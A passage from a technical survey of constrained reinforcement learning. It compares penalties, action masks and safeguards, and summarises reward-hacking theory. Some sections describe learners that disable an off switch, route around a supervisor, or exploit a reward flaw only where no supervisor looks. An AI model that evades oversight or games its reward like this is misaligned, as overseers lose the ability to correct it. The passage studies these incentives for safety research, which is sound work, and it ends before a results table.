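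Learning algorithms usually adjust the penalty during training, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent stays below it. In Szepesvári's simulation with one state and two actions, the policy settled only if it changed more slowly than the penalty. When the penalty changed more slowly, as it does in nearly all the papers Szepesvári had seen on this approach, the policy kept swinging between always taking one action and always taking the other.

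Another approach charges only for the excess:

J_R(π) − κ · max(0, J_c(π) − d).

In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove that, for the problem they solve at each update, charging κ times the excess over the limit has the same solutions as imposing the limit as a constraint, once κ is large enough. In the two-state example, any κ above 1 makes moving a third of the time the single best policy. However, the charge depends on the policy's average cost, so it isn't a reward for individual steps. How large κ must be depends on an unknown multiplier, and the worst-case error from working with samples grows with κ. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth charges, such as the square of the excess, typically match the limit exactly only as their coefficient goes to infinity.

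The size of a penalty can also correspond to how strictly a limit applies. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds a record of past costs to the state. An infinite penalty then makes the limit hold in every possible run, while a large enough finite penalty bounds the probability of breaking it.

### Fixed penalties or stated limits

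Because the right size for a penalty is hard to find, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that deep learning in general should not use fixed penalties. Their examples come from outside reinforcement learning. When they trained a neural network to use at most half of its connections, they needed seven training runs to find a suitable penalty, while a method that adjusts the penalty during training can reach the target in one.

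In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. An adjustable penalty hit it for 15 of 20 settings of its step size. The classifier reached 84% accuracy with the adjustable penalty, compared with 74% with the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. The paper acknowledges that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked.

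They also argue that stated limits make developers more accountable, because loosening a limit visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. They acknowledge that a penalty suits a preference with no clear threshold, that constrained training can oscillate, and that a limit met on the training data may be violated on new data. They recommend enforcing the requirement directly where the structure of the problem allows it, as an action mask does for forbidden actions.

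### Shaping as a first guess

A penalty can turn a change to the reward into something like a restriction, whereas a potential-based bonus can amount to no more than a choice of initial values, as mentioned earlier. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, the online version of the 2003 note, gives a short proof. After each step, the agent with the bonus moves one entry of its table of estimated returns, Q(s, a), by a fraction of the error

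r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

For the agent without the bonus, whose entries Q′(s, a) start higher by Φ(s), the error is

r + γ max Q′(s′, ·) − Q′(s, a).

Substituting Q′ = Q + Φ turns this into the first expression, so the gap between the tables never changes. The gap is the same for every action in a state, so the agents behave alike under any exploration rule that depends only on differences between the estimates, as most common rules do.

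Wiewiora concludes that a designer who uses a table could simply set its initial values instead of shaping the reward. A badly chosen potential therefore carries the same risk as badly chosen initial values. If the values are too low, the agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a perfect potential, equal to the best possible return from each state. After shaping, the right action is worth 0 and every other action is worth less. If the table starts at 0, untried wrong actions look as good as the right one, so the agent can waste time trying them. Starting the table slightly below 0 makes the right action stand out once the agent has tried it.

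*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the conditions for an exact match as unrealistically strict.

Initial values can also act like a mask. If the designer gives one action a very low initial estimate, an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate won't try it while another action has a higher one. An agent that sometimes acts at random will eventually try the action and correct the estimate, so the designer's mistake may not be permanent.

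### What equivalence at the optimum leaves out

An agent with a penalty usually has to push the door to discover the penalty, while a masked agent never pushes it. Thomas and colleagues make this point about agents that learn without a model of their surroundings, and their method lets the agent make many of its mistakes in a learned simulation instead. The difference between a penalty and a mask matters a great deal when the agent is driving on a road, though it matters little in a video game.

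An oversized penalty also causes large losses of reward when the agent explores. Suppose the corridor agent can step forward, step back, push or wait, and picks one of these at random on every tenth step. It pushes the door by accident on 2.5% of steps. With a penalty of 130, the size given by the general formula, these accidents reduce the reward by an average of 3.25 per step, which is more than the bonus of 3 for a step towards the goal. With a penalty of 1.6, they reduce it by 0.04. The best policy is the same in both cases, but the agent learns from very different rewards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found in a small grid world that large penalties for entering lava lengthened training, while small ones produced unsafe policies.

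A penalty that was large enough can become too small when the designer changes another part of the reward, while a mask would need no adjustment. In the corridor with a bonus of b = 2, a penalty of 1 per push is sufficient, because pushing forever is worth 10 and entering the goal is worth 12. If the designer raises b to 3, pushing forever is worth 20 and becomes the best behaviour again.

A moderate penalty has an advantage over a ban when the designer is wrong about the action itself. If the goal is behind the agent and there are no bonuses, an agent banned from stepping backwards loses the full reward of 10. With a penalty of 2 for stepping backwards, entering the goal is still worth 8, so the agent goes there. A penalty above 10 would keep it away, as a ban does. A moderate penalty lets a high enough reward override the designer's advice, which helps if the advice is mistaken but does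 harm if the reward is set wrongly.

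## Imperfect rewards on smaller sets of policies

Penalties and bans change which policy is best, but a real learner may stop at a policy that is far from the best. A designer with an imperfect reward would therefore like a stronger guarantee that changes in behaviour which raise the proxy return never lower the true return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how the possibility of this guarantee depends on which policies the agent may use. This result is the main mathematical argument for restricting the agent's choices.

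### Hackable and unhackable rewards

Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are hackable relative to a policy set Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If Π contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. One reward may still rank π′ higher while the other ranks the two policies equally. The definition makes no assumption about how the agent learns, and it covers any move from one permitted policy to another because more training sometimes suddenly produces very different behaviour.

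Two kinds of unhackable reward are easy to find. A trivial reward gives every permitted policy the same return, so it can't contradict the true reward, but the agent learns nothing from it. An equivalent reward puts all permitted policies in the same order as the true reward, so any error in it doesn't matter. A designer would like something in between, an imperfect proxy that is still useful and safe.

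Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Each room has a value, and the return is the total value of the rooms it cleans. The robot doesn't randomize, so it has eight policies, one for each set of rooms.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together |
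| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom together to the kitchen alone |

The first two proxies leave rooms out, and the last two ignore differences between rooms. Both shortcuts can be safe, but a small change in the numbers makes them unsafe. Roughly, a proxy may leave things out as long as together they matter no more than any single thing it includes.

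Restricting the robot's choices can fix the problem in the second row. Suppose the designer forbids the robot from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen without also cleaning the attic. For the seven remaining policies, the true reward is at least 1 if the robot cleans the attic and at most 1 if it doesn't. The proxy therefore no longer reverses any comparison between policies, although neither reward has changed.

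The last row shows that a hackable proxy may cause little trouble in practice. A robot that fully maximizes this proxy cleans all three rooms, which is also the best policy under the true reward. The proxy causes trouble only if the robot has to choose between cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the other two rooms, or if it passes through those policies while learning.

### Why randomizing rules out the middle ground

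The first row of the table is safe only because the robot never randomizes. If it always cleans the attic and nothing else, its proxy return and its true return are both 1. If it cleans the attic on 90% of days and the kitchen every day, its proxy return is 0.9 and its true return is 1.9. The second policy has a lower proxy return but a higher true return, so the two rewards are hackable.

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this example. If a policy set contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on that policy set. A set of policies is open if, for each policy it contains, it also contains every policy with only slightly different action probabilities. The set of all policies that give every action some positive probability is open, so the theorem covers an agent with no restrictions. For such an agent, a proxy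 is trivial (and so useless), equivalent to the true reward, or hackable.

The proof describes each policy by its visit counts. The visit count of a state and an action is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted by γ:

F(s, a) = E[number of discounted visits to (s, a)].

The return is then a weighted sum, with the rewards as weights:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a).

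Each policy becomes a point in a space with one coordinate for every state-action pair. The return is a linear function of that point, so policies with the same return lie on a flat surface. In two dimensions, this surface is a straight line, like a contour line on an evenly sloping hillside.

Small changes to the action probabilities of a policy inside the open set can move its visit counts a little in any direction the environment allows. One flat surface through these visit counts contains the policies with the same proxy return, and another contains those with the same true return. If the two surfaces cross, there is a wedge between them where the proxy return is higher than the starting policy's and the true return is lower. Some policies in this wedge are close enough to the starting policy to be in the permitted set, so the rewards are hackable.

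Two rewards that are unhackable must therefore have the same flat surfaces and increase in the same direction across them. Because the returns are linear, rewards that match in this way around one point match everywhere, including on policies far outside the open set. The argument doesn't depend on how the environment works or on how close the proxy is to the true reward.

The proof depends on using visit counts, because returns are generally not linear in the action probabilities. An agent that tosses a coin once and keeps walking left or right from then on behaves very differently from one that tosses a coin at every step, although both choose left half the time. Much of the technical work in the proof is showing that an open set of action probabilities corresponds to an open set of visit counts.

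One might hope to avoid the theorem by ignoring policies that no competent learner would end up with. Skalse and colleagues consider the set of policies whose return is within some margin ε of the best. This set still contains an open set, because a slight change to an optimal policy costs only a little return. In the cleaning example, compare two policies that both do nearly as well as possible on the proxy that ignores the kitchen:

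- Clean the attic and bedroom every day and never the kitchen. The proxy return is 2 and the true return is 2.
- Clean the bedroom and kitchen every day and the attic on 99% of days. The proxy return is 1.99 and the true return is 2.99.

An agent that switches from the second policy to the first gains 0.01 under the proxy and loses 0.99 under the true reward.

Restricting the robot to nearly deterministic policies, which take one particular action in each state with at least a fixed high probability, doesn't avoid the problem either. A robot that cleans only the attic has a return of 1 under both rewards. If it cleans the attic on 99% of days and the kitchen on 5%, chosen independently, it still cleans only the attic on about 94% of days. Its proxy return falls to 0.99 while its true return rises to 1.04. The set of nearly deterministic policies contains an open set because the robot can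 vary these small probabilities freely.

### A finite list of policies

More encouragingly, Theorem 2 shows that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to that reward. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the deterministic policies form a finite set.

The proof constructs the new reward by gradually changing the true reward toward its own negative, which would reverse every preference. Because the set of policies is finite, there is a first point at which two policies that the true reward ranked differently have equal value, and the construction stops there. No preference has reversed yet, so the new reward is unhackable with respect to the true one. At least one preference has disappeared, so the two rewards aren't equivalent. The gradual change also has to avoid rewards under which all the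 policies have equal value.

The theorem originally required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. If they do, every difference in return is a multiple of the same number. When one difference shrinks to zero, all of them do, and the recipe produces a trivial reward. Two points always lie on a line, so the list needs at least three policies. The paper calls the omission minor, since designers can easily meet the extra condition.

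A guarantee that a reward is unhackable may cover only a few policies. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct a proxy reward by asking a person whether they prefer the trained agent's behaviour or that of a reference policy. They prove that, once the trained policy stops changing, the repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable relative to the set of those two policies, assuming, among other things, that the person's answers contain no errors. The guarantee covers only the comparison between these two policies, not a third policy that further training might produce. In their simulation of insulin treatment, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made performance on the true reward worse, though it did not in their simulations of traffic and a pandemic.

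Theorem 2 establishes that some safe proxy exists for each true reward, but not that the designer's own proxy is safe. In the table above, the proxy 1, 1, 0 is safe and the proxy 1, 0, 0 is not, even though the robot and its eight policies are the same. The proof's method for constructing a safe proxy doesn't help in practice because it requires the true reward, and a designer who could write that down wouldn't need a proxy.

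Checking a given proxy is also hard. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for it even in the cleaning example, where the designer has to make sure that the two rewards never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. The eight policies in that example make 28 pairs. An environment with ten states and four actions has about a million deterministic policies, which make about 550 billion pairs, and each comparison requires the true returns.

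### Which restrictions the theorems cover

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to prevent reward hacking by limiting either the set of possible policies or optimization, unless they give up optimizing rewards. However, many restrictions used in practice don't produce a finite set of policies.

An action mask usually leaves infinitely many policies. If it permits two actions in some state, the agent can choose the first with any probability from 0 to 1. Theorem 1 doesn't apply directly to the masked set, because "open" refers to the full space of policies and the mask fixes some probabilities at zero. But the designer can describe the same task as a smaller environment with only the permitted actions, repeating actions in states that permit fewer than others, and Theorem 1 applies to that environment. So if a masked agent can still randomize, the only safe proxies are trivial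 ones and those that order all the remaining policies correctly.

A mask can still help, because it leaves fewer comparisons for the proxy to get right. In a single decision with two permitted actions, any two non-trivial rewards either agree completely or are exact opposites. This is why the corridor was safe with both loopholes banned. A mask works by making the proxy correct on the permitted set, whereas Theorem 2 also allows proxies that remain partly wrong.

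Replacing a continuous control with a few fixed settings has a similar limit. It makes the list of actions finite, but the list of policies stays infinite if the agent may randomize among the settings. (Experiments on how finely to divide an agent's actions raise a separate question, which is how much a capable agent can do with them.)

Other restrictions do produce finite sets:

- **Deterministic policies.** The agent always takes the same action in the same state, and the numbers of states and actions are finite.
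- **A fixed amount of exploration.** The agent has one preferred action in each state and acts at random exactly 5% of the time, say. If it could vary the 5% freely, the set would be infinite again.
- **A list of approved controllers.** Engineers build several complete policies in advance and the agent only selects among them, without mixing them.

Some infinite sets contain no open set, and neither theorem covers them. Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy can be safe on some of these sets and hackable on others. Suppose policies A, B and C have true returns of 3, 1 and 0, and the proxy gives them 3, 0 and 0. If the agent may use A or any mixture of B and C, the proxy is safe, because it gives all those mixtures 0 and ranks A above them. If the agent may instead use B or any mixture of A and C, the proxy is hackable. A mixture with 10% of A has a return of 0.3 under both rewards, so the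 proxy ranks it above B, even though B's true return is 1.

Limited policy classes often fall into this gap. The agent in Sutton and Barto's corridor can vary only one probability, which gives it infinitely many policies but not an open set of them. A learned correction to a base controller usually involves continuous movements, but the theorems assume finitely many states and actions. If the designer lets the agent deviate slightly from a base policy that gives every action some probability, the permitted set contains an open set and Theorem 1 applies. A small enough deviation limits how much true return the agent can lose, but increasing the proxy return can still reduce the true return.

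### How strict the definition is

Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". A single reversed comparison makes two rewards hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no learner would ever encounter the two policies. Rewards can also count as hackable because excellent behaviour scores badly on the proxy. In their example, an agent that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it does no harm if the proxy fails to reward that. They stress that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur.

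Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a designer who knows a pair is hackable still doesn't know whether the resulting policy will be beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic. They would first compare having the agent with having none. A cleaning robot that skips the kitchen falls short of the best policy but still does some good, whereas one that knocks over a vase may do harm, but not a catastrophic amount.

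Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy more strongly first raises the true return and then lowers it. They generated thousands of small environments, including grid worlds and random ones, with proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Theorem 1 implies that nearly all imperfect proxies are hackable in such environments, so most hackable proxies did not produce this pattern. Randomly generated rewards may fail differently from rewards that people write.

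The same study tested a limit on optimization. The designer supplies an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, treated as directions in the space of visit counts. Training stops when a further step might lower the return under some reward within that angle of the proxy. Stopping early prevented the fall in every experiment, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The protection may fail if the designer's bound is too small.

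*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls the requirement of unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and proposes a different test. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires only that the proxy and the true reward be correlated in the situations that policy encounters. Under this test, hacking occurs if an agent optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. But self-driving cars that maximize average speed block the highway entrance, so traffic already on the highway moves fast while other cars wait indefinitely.

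Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the proxy return when the agent visits situations and takes actions that are rare under the base policy. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true return, but it applies only if the agent never does anything that the base policy never does. In the traffic simulation, the base policy had a true return of about −2,280, and training without the penalty lowered the return to −57,380. With the penalty at its best setting, the return was −1,150, close to the −930 of an agent trained on the true reward. A designer without access to the true reward would have to find that setting some other way.

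Laidlaw and colleagues are also sceptical of constraints, which they say only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. The cleaning example partly supports them. To ban the one harmful combination of rooms, the designer had to know that the bedroom and kitchen together were worth more than the attic, and could have used that knowledge to correct the proxy. Restriction works better when the designer can recognize a bad behaviour but can't say how much everything else is worth.

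### When the agent's model of the world is wrong

Some agents learn a world model, an estimate of how actions lead from one state to another, and choose their policies by planning with it. Even if the reward is correct, an error in the model can make a bad policy look good. Suppose the can robot has a correct reward and only two permitted policies, one for each route to its charger. If its map wrongly shows the longer route as the shorter one, the robot picks the longer route.

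*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by analogy with hacking. Two models are exploitable relative to a policy set if the set contains two policies that the models rank in opposite orders under the same reward. The counterpart of Theorem 1 is that, on any policy set that contains an open set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result again covers the sets of near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies. Because returns are not linear in a model's probabilities, the proof requires a different method, which is to find a small change of policy that raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other.

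Theorem 2 has no such counterpart. The paper gives an example with three permitted policies and two states, each with one rewarded and one unrewarded action. The first policy always takes the rewarded action, the second never does, and the third does so in only one of the states. The first policy ranks best and the second worst, whatever the model predicts about movement between the states. All models therefore rank the policies the same way, so no safe pair of models can rank them differently.

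No model can mislead the agent in this example, so nothing goes wrong. The example shows that a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that an imperfect but safe model exists, which is weaker than showing that every wrong model does harm on a finite set. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets do guarantee such a model.

It does prove a guarantee that holds for every policy set, provided the designer tolerates small reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any action in any state. The model and the real world never reverse the order of two policies by more than ε on both sides if

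1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The left side is roughly the number of steps the agent plans ahead. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is 10. A designer who tolerates reversals of up to 1, a tenth of that, needs a model whose error is at most about 1.2%. With γ = 0.99 and the same relative tolerance, the error must be at most about 0.11%.

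## Whether the learner adapts to the restriction

So far a restriction has meant a shorter list of policies. In practice something has to enforce it, and the designer can choose where. A mask sits inside the policy, so the agent never chooses a forbidden action. A safeguard acts after the policy, so the agent can choose any action, but a forbidden choice is replaced with another action. The restriction can also be part of the environment, like a locked door that the agent can keep trying to open.

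The best permitted behaviour can be the same in each case, but a learner may, depending on its learning rule, treat a safeguard or a locked door as one more fact about the task and plan around it.

### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares masking with two other safeguards. Replacement swaps a forbidden action for a permitted one, chosen at random or supplied by a failsafe controller. Projection swaps it for the nearest permitted action. Suppose a robot's wheels can turn 40° either way, only 20° is permitted, and the agent chooses 30°. Projection gives 20°, and random replacement gives any angle within the limit. The mask the paper proposes for continuous controls shrinks the whole range, in this case by half, so 30° becomes 15°.

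If the agent chooses a steering angle of 30° but a safeguard turns the wheels 20°, the learning rule can credit the resulting reward to the chosen action or to the executed one. This ambiguity does not arise with a mask on a list of actions. With a safeguard, the rule can also subtract a penalty from the chosen action's reward whenever the safeguard intervenes.

Krasowski and colleagues tested these options with five deep learning algorithms, mainly on a simulated quadrotor that has to hover. Every method kept the quadrotor within its safety limits throughout training. Random replacement gave the highest average reward, and a penalty for each intervention improved both replacement and projection. Crediting the executed action improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement. Safe behaviour and good behaviour largely coincide in hovering, so the ranking may differ on other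 tasks.

Whether the learner adapts may also depend on when the restriction is introduced. Grams (2023), in *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning*, compared similar methods on an obstacle-avoidance task. When the agents had trained without obstacles, only masking a list of discrete actions worked. This may be because an agent with a separate value for each action can choose the best one still available.

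### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one element to the Markov decision process, a function

P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. The policy's action is the one the agent chooses, with probability π(a | s). The executed action is the one that affects the environment, and its probabilities form a second policy, π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s). An action mask is a special case in which P_A sets forbidden actions to zero and scales up the rest. The function can also describe a supervisor who takes over, a worn motor, or an overseer who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

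Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a learner might gain reward by adapting to such overrides. A learner with an adversarial state incentive prefers policies that lead to states where overrides interfere less, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. A learner with an adversarial policy incentive prefers policies that reduce the override in the present state, for example by choosing actions that don't trigger it.

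Either incentive can arise even if the agent does not observe overrides, because training can favour policies that happen to avoid them. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes this explicit by redrawing the model's diagram so that each decision depends on the state but not on the result of the override.

### Which learning rules take overrides into account

Direct reward maximization tries whole policies and keeps those that collect the most reward. Evolution strategies, which vary a policy at random and select the best variants, work this way. Langlois and Everitt's first proposition is that a policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal with the overrides in place. Direct reward maximization therefore has both incentives.

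Q-learning is the table-based rule from Wiewiora's proof. In this model, it credits each reward to the executed action and moves the entry Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, ·).

The maximum in Q-learning's formula covers all actions in the next state, including any that an override would block. The second proposition follows because P_A does not appear in the formula. The solution is therefore the optimal policy for the same task without overrides, and Q-learning gives the agent neither incentive.

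Sarsa, a related rule, replaces the maximum with the value of one successor action, Q(s′, a′). Without overrides, it is clear which action that is. With them, the designer has two options:

- **Virtual Sarsa** draws a′ from the agent's own policy. By the third proposition, its solution is the same as Q-learning's.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that was executed. By the fourth proposition, its estimates are the true returns of the executed policy. It therefore allows for overrides in later states, but still picks its present action as if that action were sure to go through. This gives it a state incentive and no policy incentive.

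Empirical Sarsa's objective may have no solution. In an example from Langlois and Everitt, action 1 ends the task with a reward of 2, action 2 ends it with a reward of −2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again, with γ = 0.9. An override turns action 3 into action 2 only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. Otherwise, action 3 is worth more than 2, so the agent should always choose it. Once it always does, action 3 is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the agent should switch to action 1.

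When a solution exists, all three table-based rules converge to it, provided the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. An override that always blocks an action violates this condition. Orseau and Armstrong met the same difficulty in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), where they proved that Q-learning can learn to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. In their proof, the probability of obeying an interruption rises towards 1 slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring. They also showed that ordinary Sarsa lacks this property but gains it if it draws the successor action from the agent's own policy.

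### Two routes to the depot

Suppose the can robot can take either of two routes to deliver its cans to a depot. The short route crosses a loading yard, where the robot can drive fast and earn 10 or drive slowly and earn 8. Half the time when it chooses to drive fast, a supervisor stops it and it earns 0. The long route has no supervisor, and the robot earns 6 for taking it. The robot chooses a route in one step and drives it in the next, with γ = 0.9.

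| Learning rule | Route | Choice in the yard | Estimated return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Short | Fast | 9 | 4.5 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Short | Fast | 9 | 4.5 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Long | Fast, if it went there | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Direct maximization | Short | Slow | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Q-learning assigns driving fast a value of 10 because it counts the trips on which the supervisor intervened as stopping. It values the short route at 0.9 × 10 = 9, but the robot actually gets 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Empirical Sarsa also assigns driving fast a value of 10 and would choose it in the yard. But its estimate for the short route includes the stops, so it values that route at 4.5 and takes the long one, worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Direct maximization compares complete policies and finds that driving slowly through the yard is best.

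A mask gives Q-learning the same result if the designer applies it in the update as well as in the choice of action. With fast driving masked in both, the maximum in the yard is 8, the short route is worth 7.2, and the robot drives slowly. Krasowski and colleagues restrict the maximum this way when they mask a deep version of Q-learning. If the designer blocks fast driving but leaves it in the maximum, the robot may choose a route because of the value of an action it can't take.

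### The experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods in an environment where the agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality. 10% of the time, it ends up in the one it didn't choose. It can then complete the task properly, which earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward, which earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real one abort, which earns −3.

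Each method produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average returns below follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of ending up in the other place.

| Learning rule | Prefers | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
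| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

A policy that chose reality and always completed the task properly would average 1.8. Only the evolution strategy averaged more, with a policy that behaves well where the supervisor looks, but it needed far more training than the others. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low returns, because their constant failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

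Two further tasks came from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one, the agent walks to a goal through a cell where an interruption has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode. It can detour to a button that disables the interruption. In the other, the agent can drink whisky on the way to the goal for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. Langlois and Everitt changed both layouts slightly and biased the random actions away from the goal.

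Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Each method's final policies were consistent across runs, although Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies while training on the off-switch task.

These results also correct an earlier explanation by Leike and colleagues, who attributed the difference to whether a rule is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it follows, or off-policy, like Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but still behaves like Q-learning, because the difference comes from the successor action used in the update.

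### How a restriction can create an incentive

Removing policies from the permitted set doesn't change how the remaining policies rank. An override leaves all the agent's choices in place but changes their outcomes, so the agent receives the return of the executed policy, J_R(π̇), instead of the return of the one it chose. Without a supervisor, the robot's options rank by return as fast through the yard (9), slow through the yard (7.2) and the long way (5.4). With the supervisor, the order is slow (7.2), long (5.4) and fast (4.5). The override reorders the options without changing the reward, much as a shaped reward could reorder them.

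The new order may be what the designer wanted, since the robot now has a reason to drive slowly. But if slow driving is impossible and people also walk along the long way, where nobody supervises, a learner that accounts for the override takes the long way and endangers the people there instead. Q-learning gives the robot no reason to avoid the supervisor, but it doesn't teach the robot to slow down either, so the supervisor can never leave.

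Researchers who build safeguards for robots often want the agent to adapt, so they penalize interventions to give it a reason to avoid triggering the safeguard. This is reasonable if the safeguard catches every unsafe action, as the mathematically verified ones in Krasowski and colleagues' *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* do when their assumptions hold. If the safeguard misses some unsafe actions, the penalty also gives the agent a reason to find them. Krasowski and colleagues warn that reward hacking could defeat the purpose of such a penalty.

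### The cost of ignoring overrides

The whisky task represents damage to the agent, and the propositions apply equally to damage and supervision. If a faulty motor stalls on half of the robot's fast drives and the robot records each stall as a stop, the figures for the depot stay the same. Q-learning keeps driving fast and collects 4.5, although 7.2 is available. By the same rule, an agent that doesn't account for its supervisor will also fail to protect its own actuators.

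Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can avoid this by deciding which overrides count as part of the environment. When damage overrides the agent's choice, the learning rule should credit the chosen action. Driving fast in the yard is then worth an average of 5 and driving slowly is worth 8, so a Q-learning agent learns to drive slowly. When a supervisor overrides the choice, the rule should credit the executed action, as before. This works only if the override depends on what the policy does in the present state, which excludes a supervisor who simulates the policy somewhere else. The designer also has to tell damage and supervision apart in advance.

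### From tables to large networks

The propositions describe objectives, and the convergence proofs assume a table with an entry for every state and action. An agent that uses a neural network shares parameters across states, never tries every action in every state, and usually trains with extra techniques that can change the outcome. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow, a deep learning agent based on Q-learning, quickly learned to avoid the whisky when its updates summed the rewards from three successive steps. Those rewards depend on the executed actions, so the estimates include some effect of the override. The researchers turned off this summing to keep the agent fully off-policy.

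*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with projection, the best achievable return is the same whether the designer treats the safeguard as part of the environment or part of the policy. This agrees with the result for Q-learning, because both versions account for the safeguard. The environment version credits the action the agent chose, and the policy version also projects the next action. For one family of methods with randomized policies, the two versions also make identical updates.

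Deterministic policies can train differently under the two versions. If the limit is 20°, choices of 21° and 40° both turn the wheels by 20° and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward which choice is closer to the permitted range. In the policy version, the learning signal for moving closer to that range is exactly zero. In the environment version, it would be zero if the network's value estimates were perfect, but errors in those estimates can leave a signal that helps. The environment version did clearly better on three of four simulated tasks, and several runs of the policy version failed to converge. With additional terms that discourage forbidden choices, the policy version matched or beat the environment version with penalties, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

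The four propositions do not cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly and are commonly used to train language models with rewards. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such methods could learn to disregard interruptions. Langlois and Everitt tested a simple one, REINFORCE, on a single choice among actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favours actions the policy makes unlikely. The three table-based rules always chose the action worth 1 and averaged a reward of −0.46, while the evolution strategy mostly chose the action worth −1 and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the actions worth 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54, a pattern that none of the analysed objectives predicts.

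## Experiments that compare penalties with masks

The most direct comparisons of penalties with masks use policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE. When the forbidden actions accomplish nothing, the mask and the penalty lead to the same best policy, so any difference in results comes from how the agents learn.

### A strategy game on four maps

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents to gather resources in μRTS, a minimal real-time strategy game. The agent gets a reward of 1 when its worker picks up a resource and 1 when the worker delivers it to the base. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. Each order has eight fields, including the square of the unit that should act. Usually only two units can take useful orders, so an agent that picks a square at random finds one of them 12.5% of the time on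 a 4×4 map and 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map.

Huang and Ontañón compared a mask with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid order. They trained four agents in each setting for 500,000 steps. They also tested the masked agents without their mask. These are the average returns:

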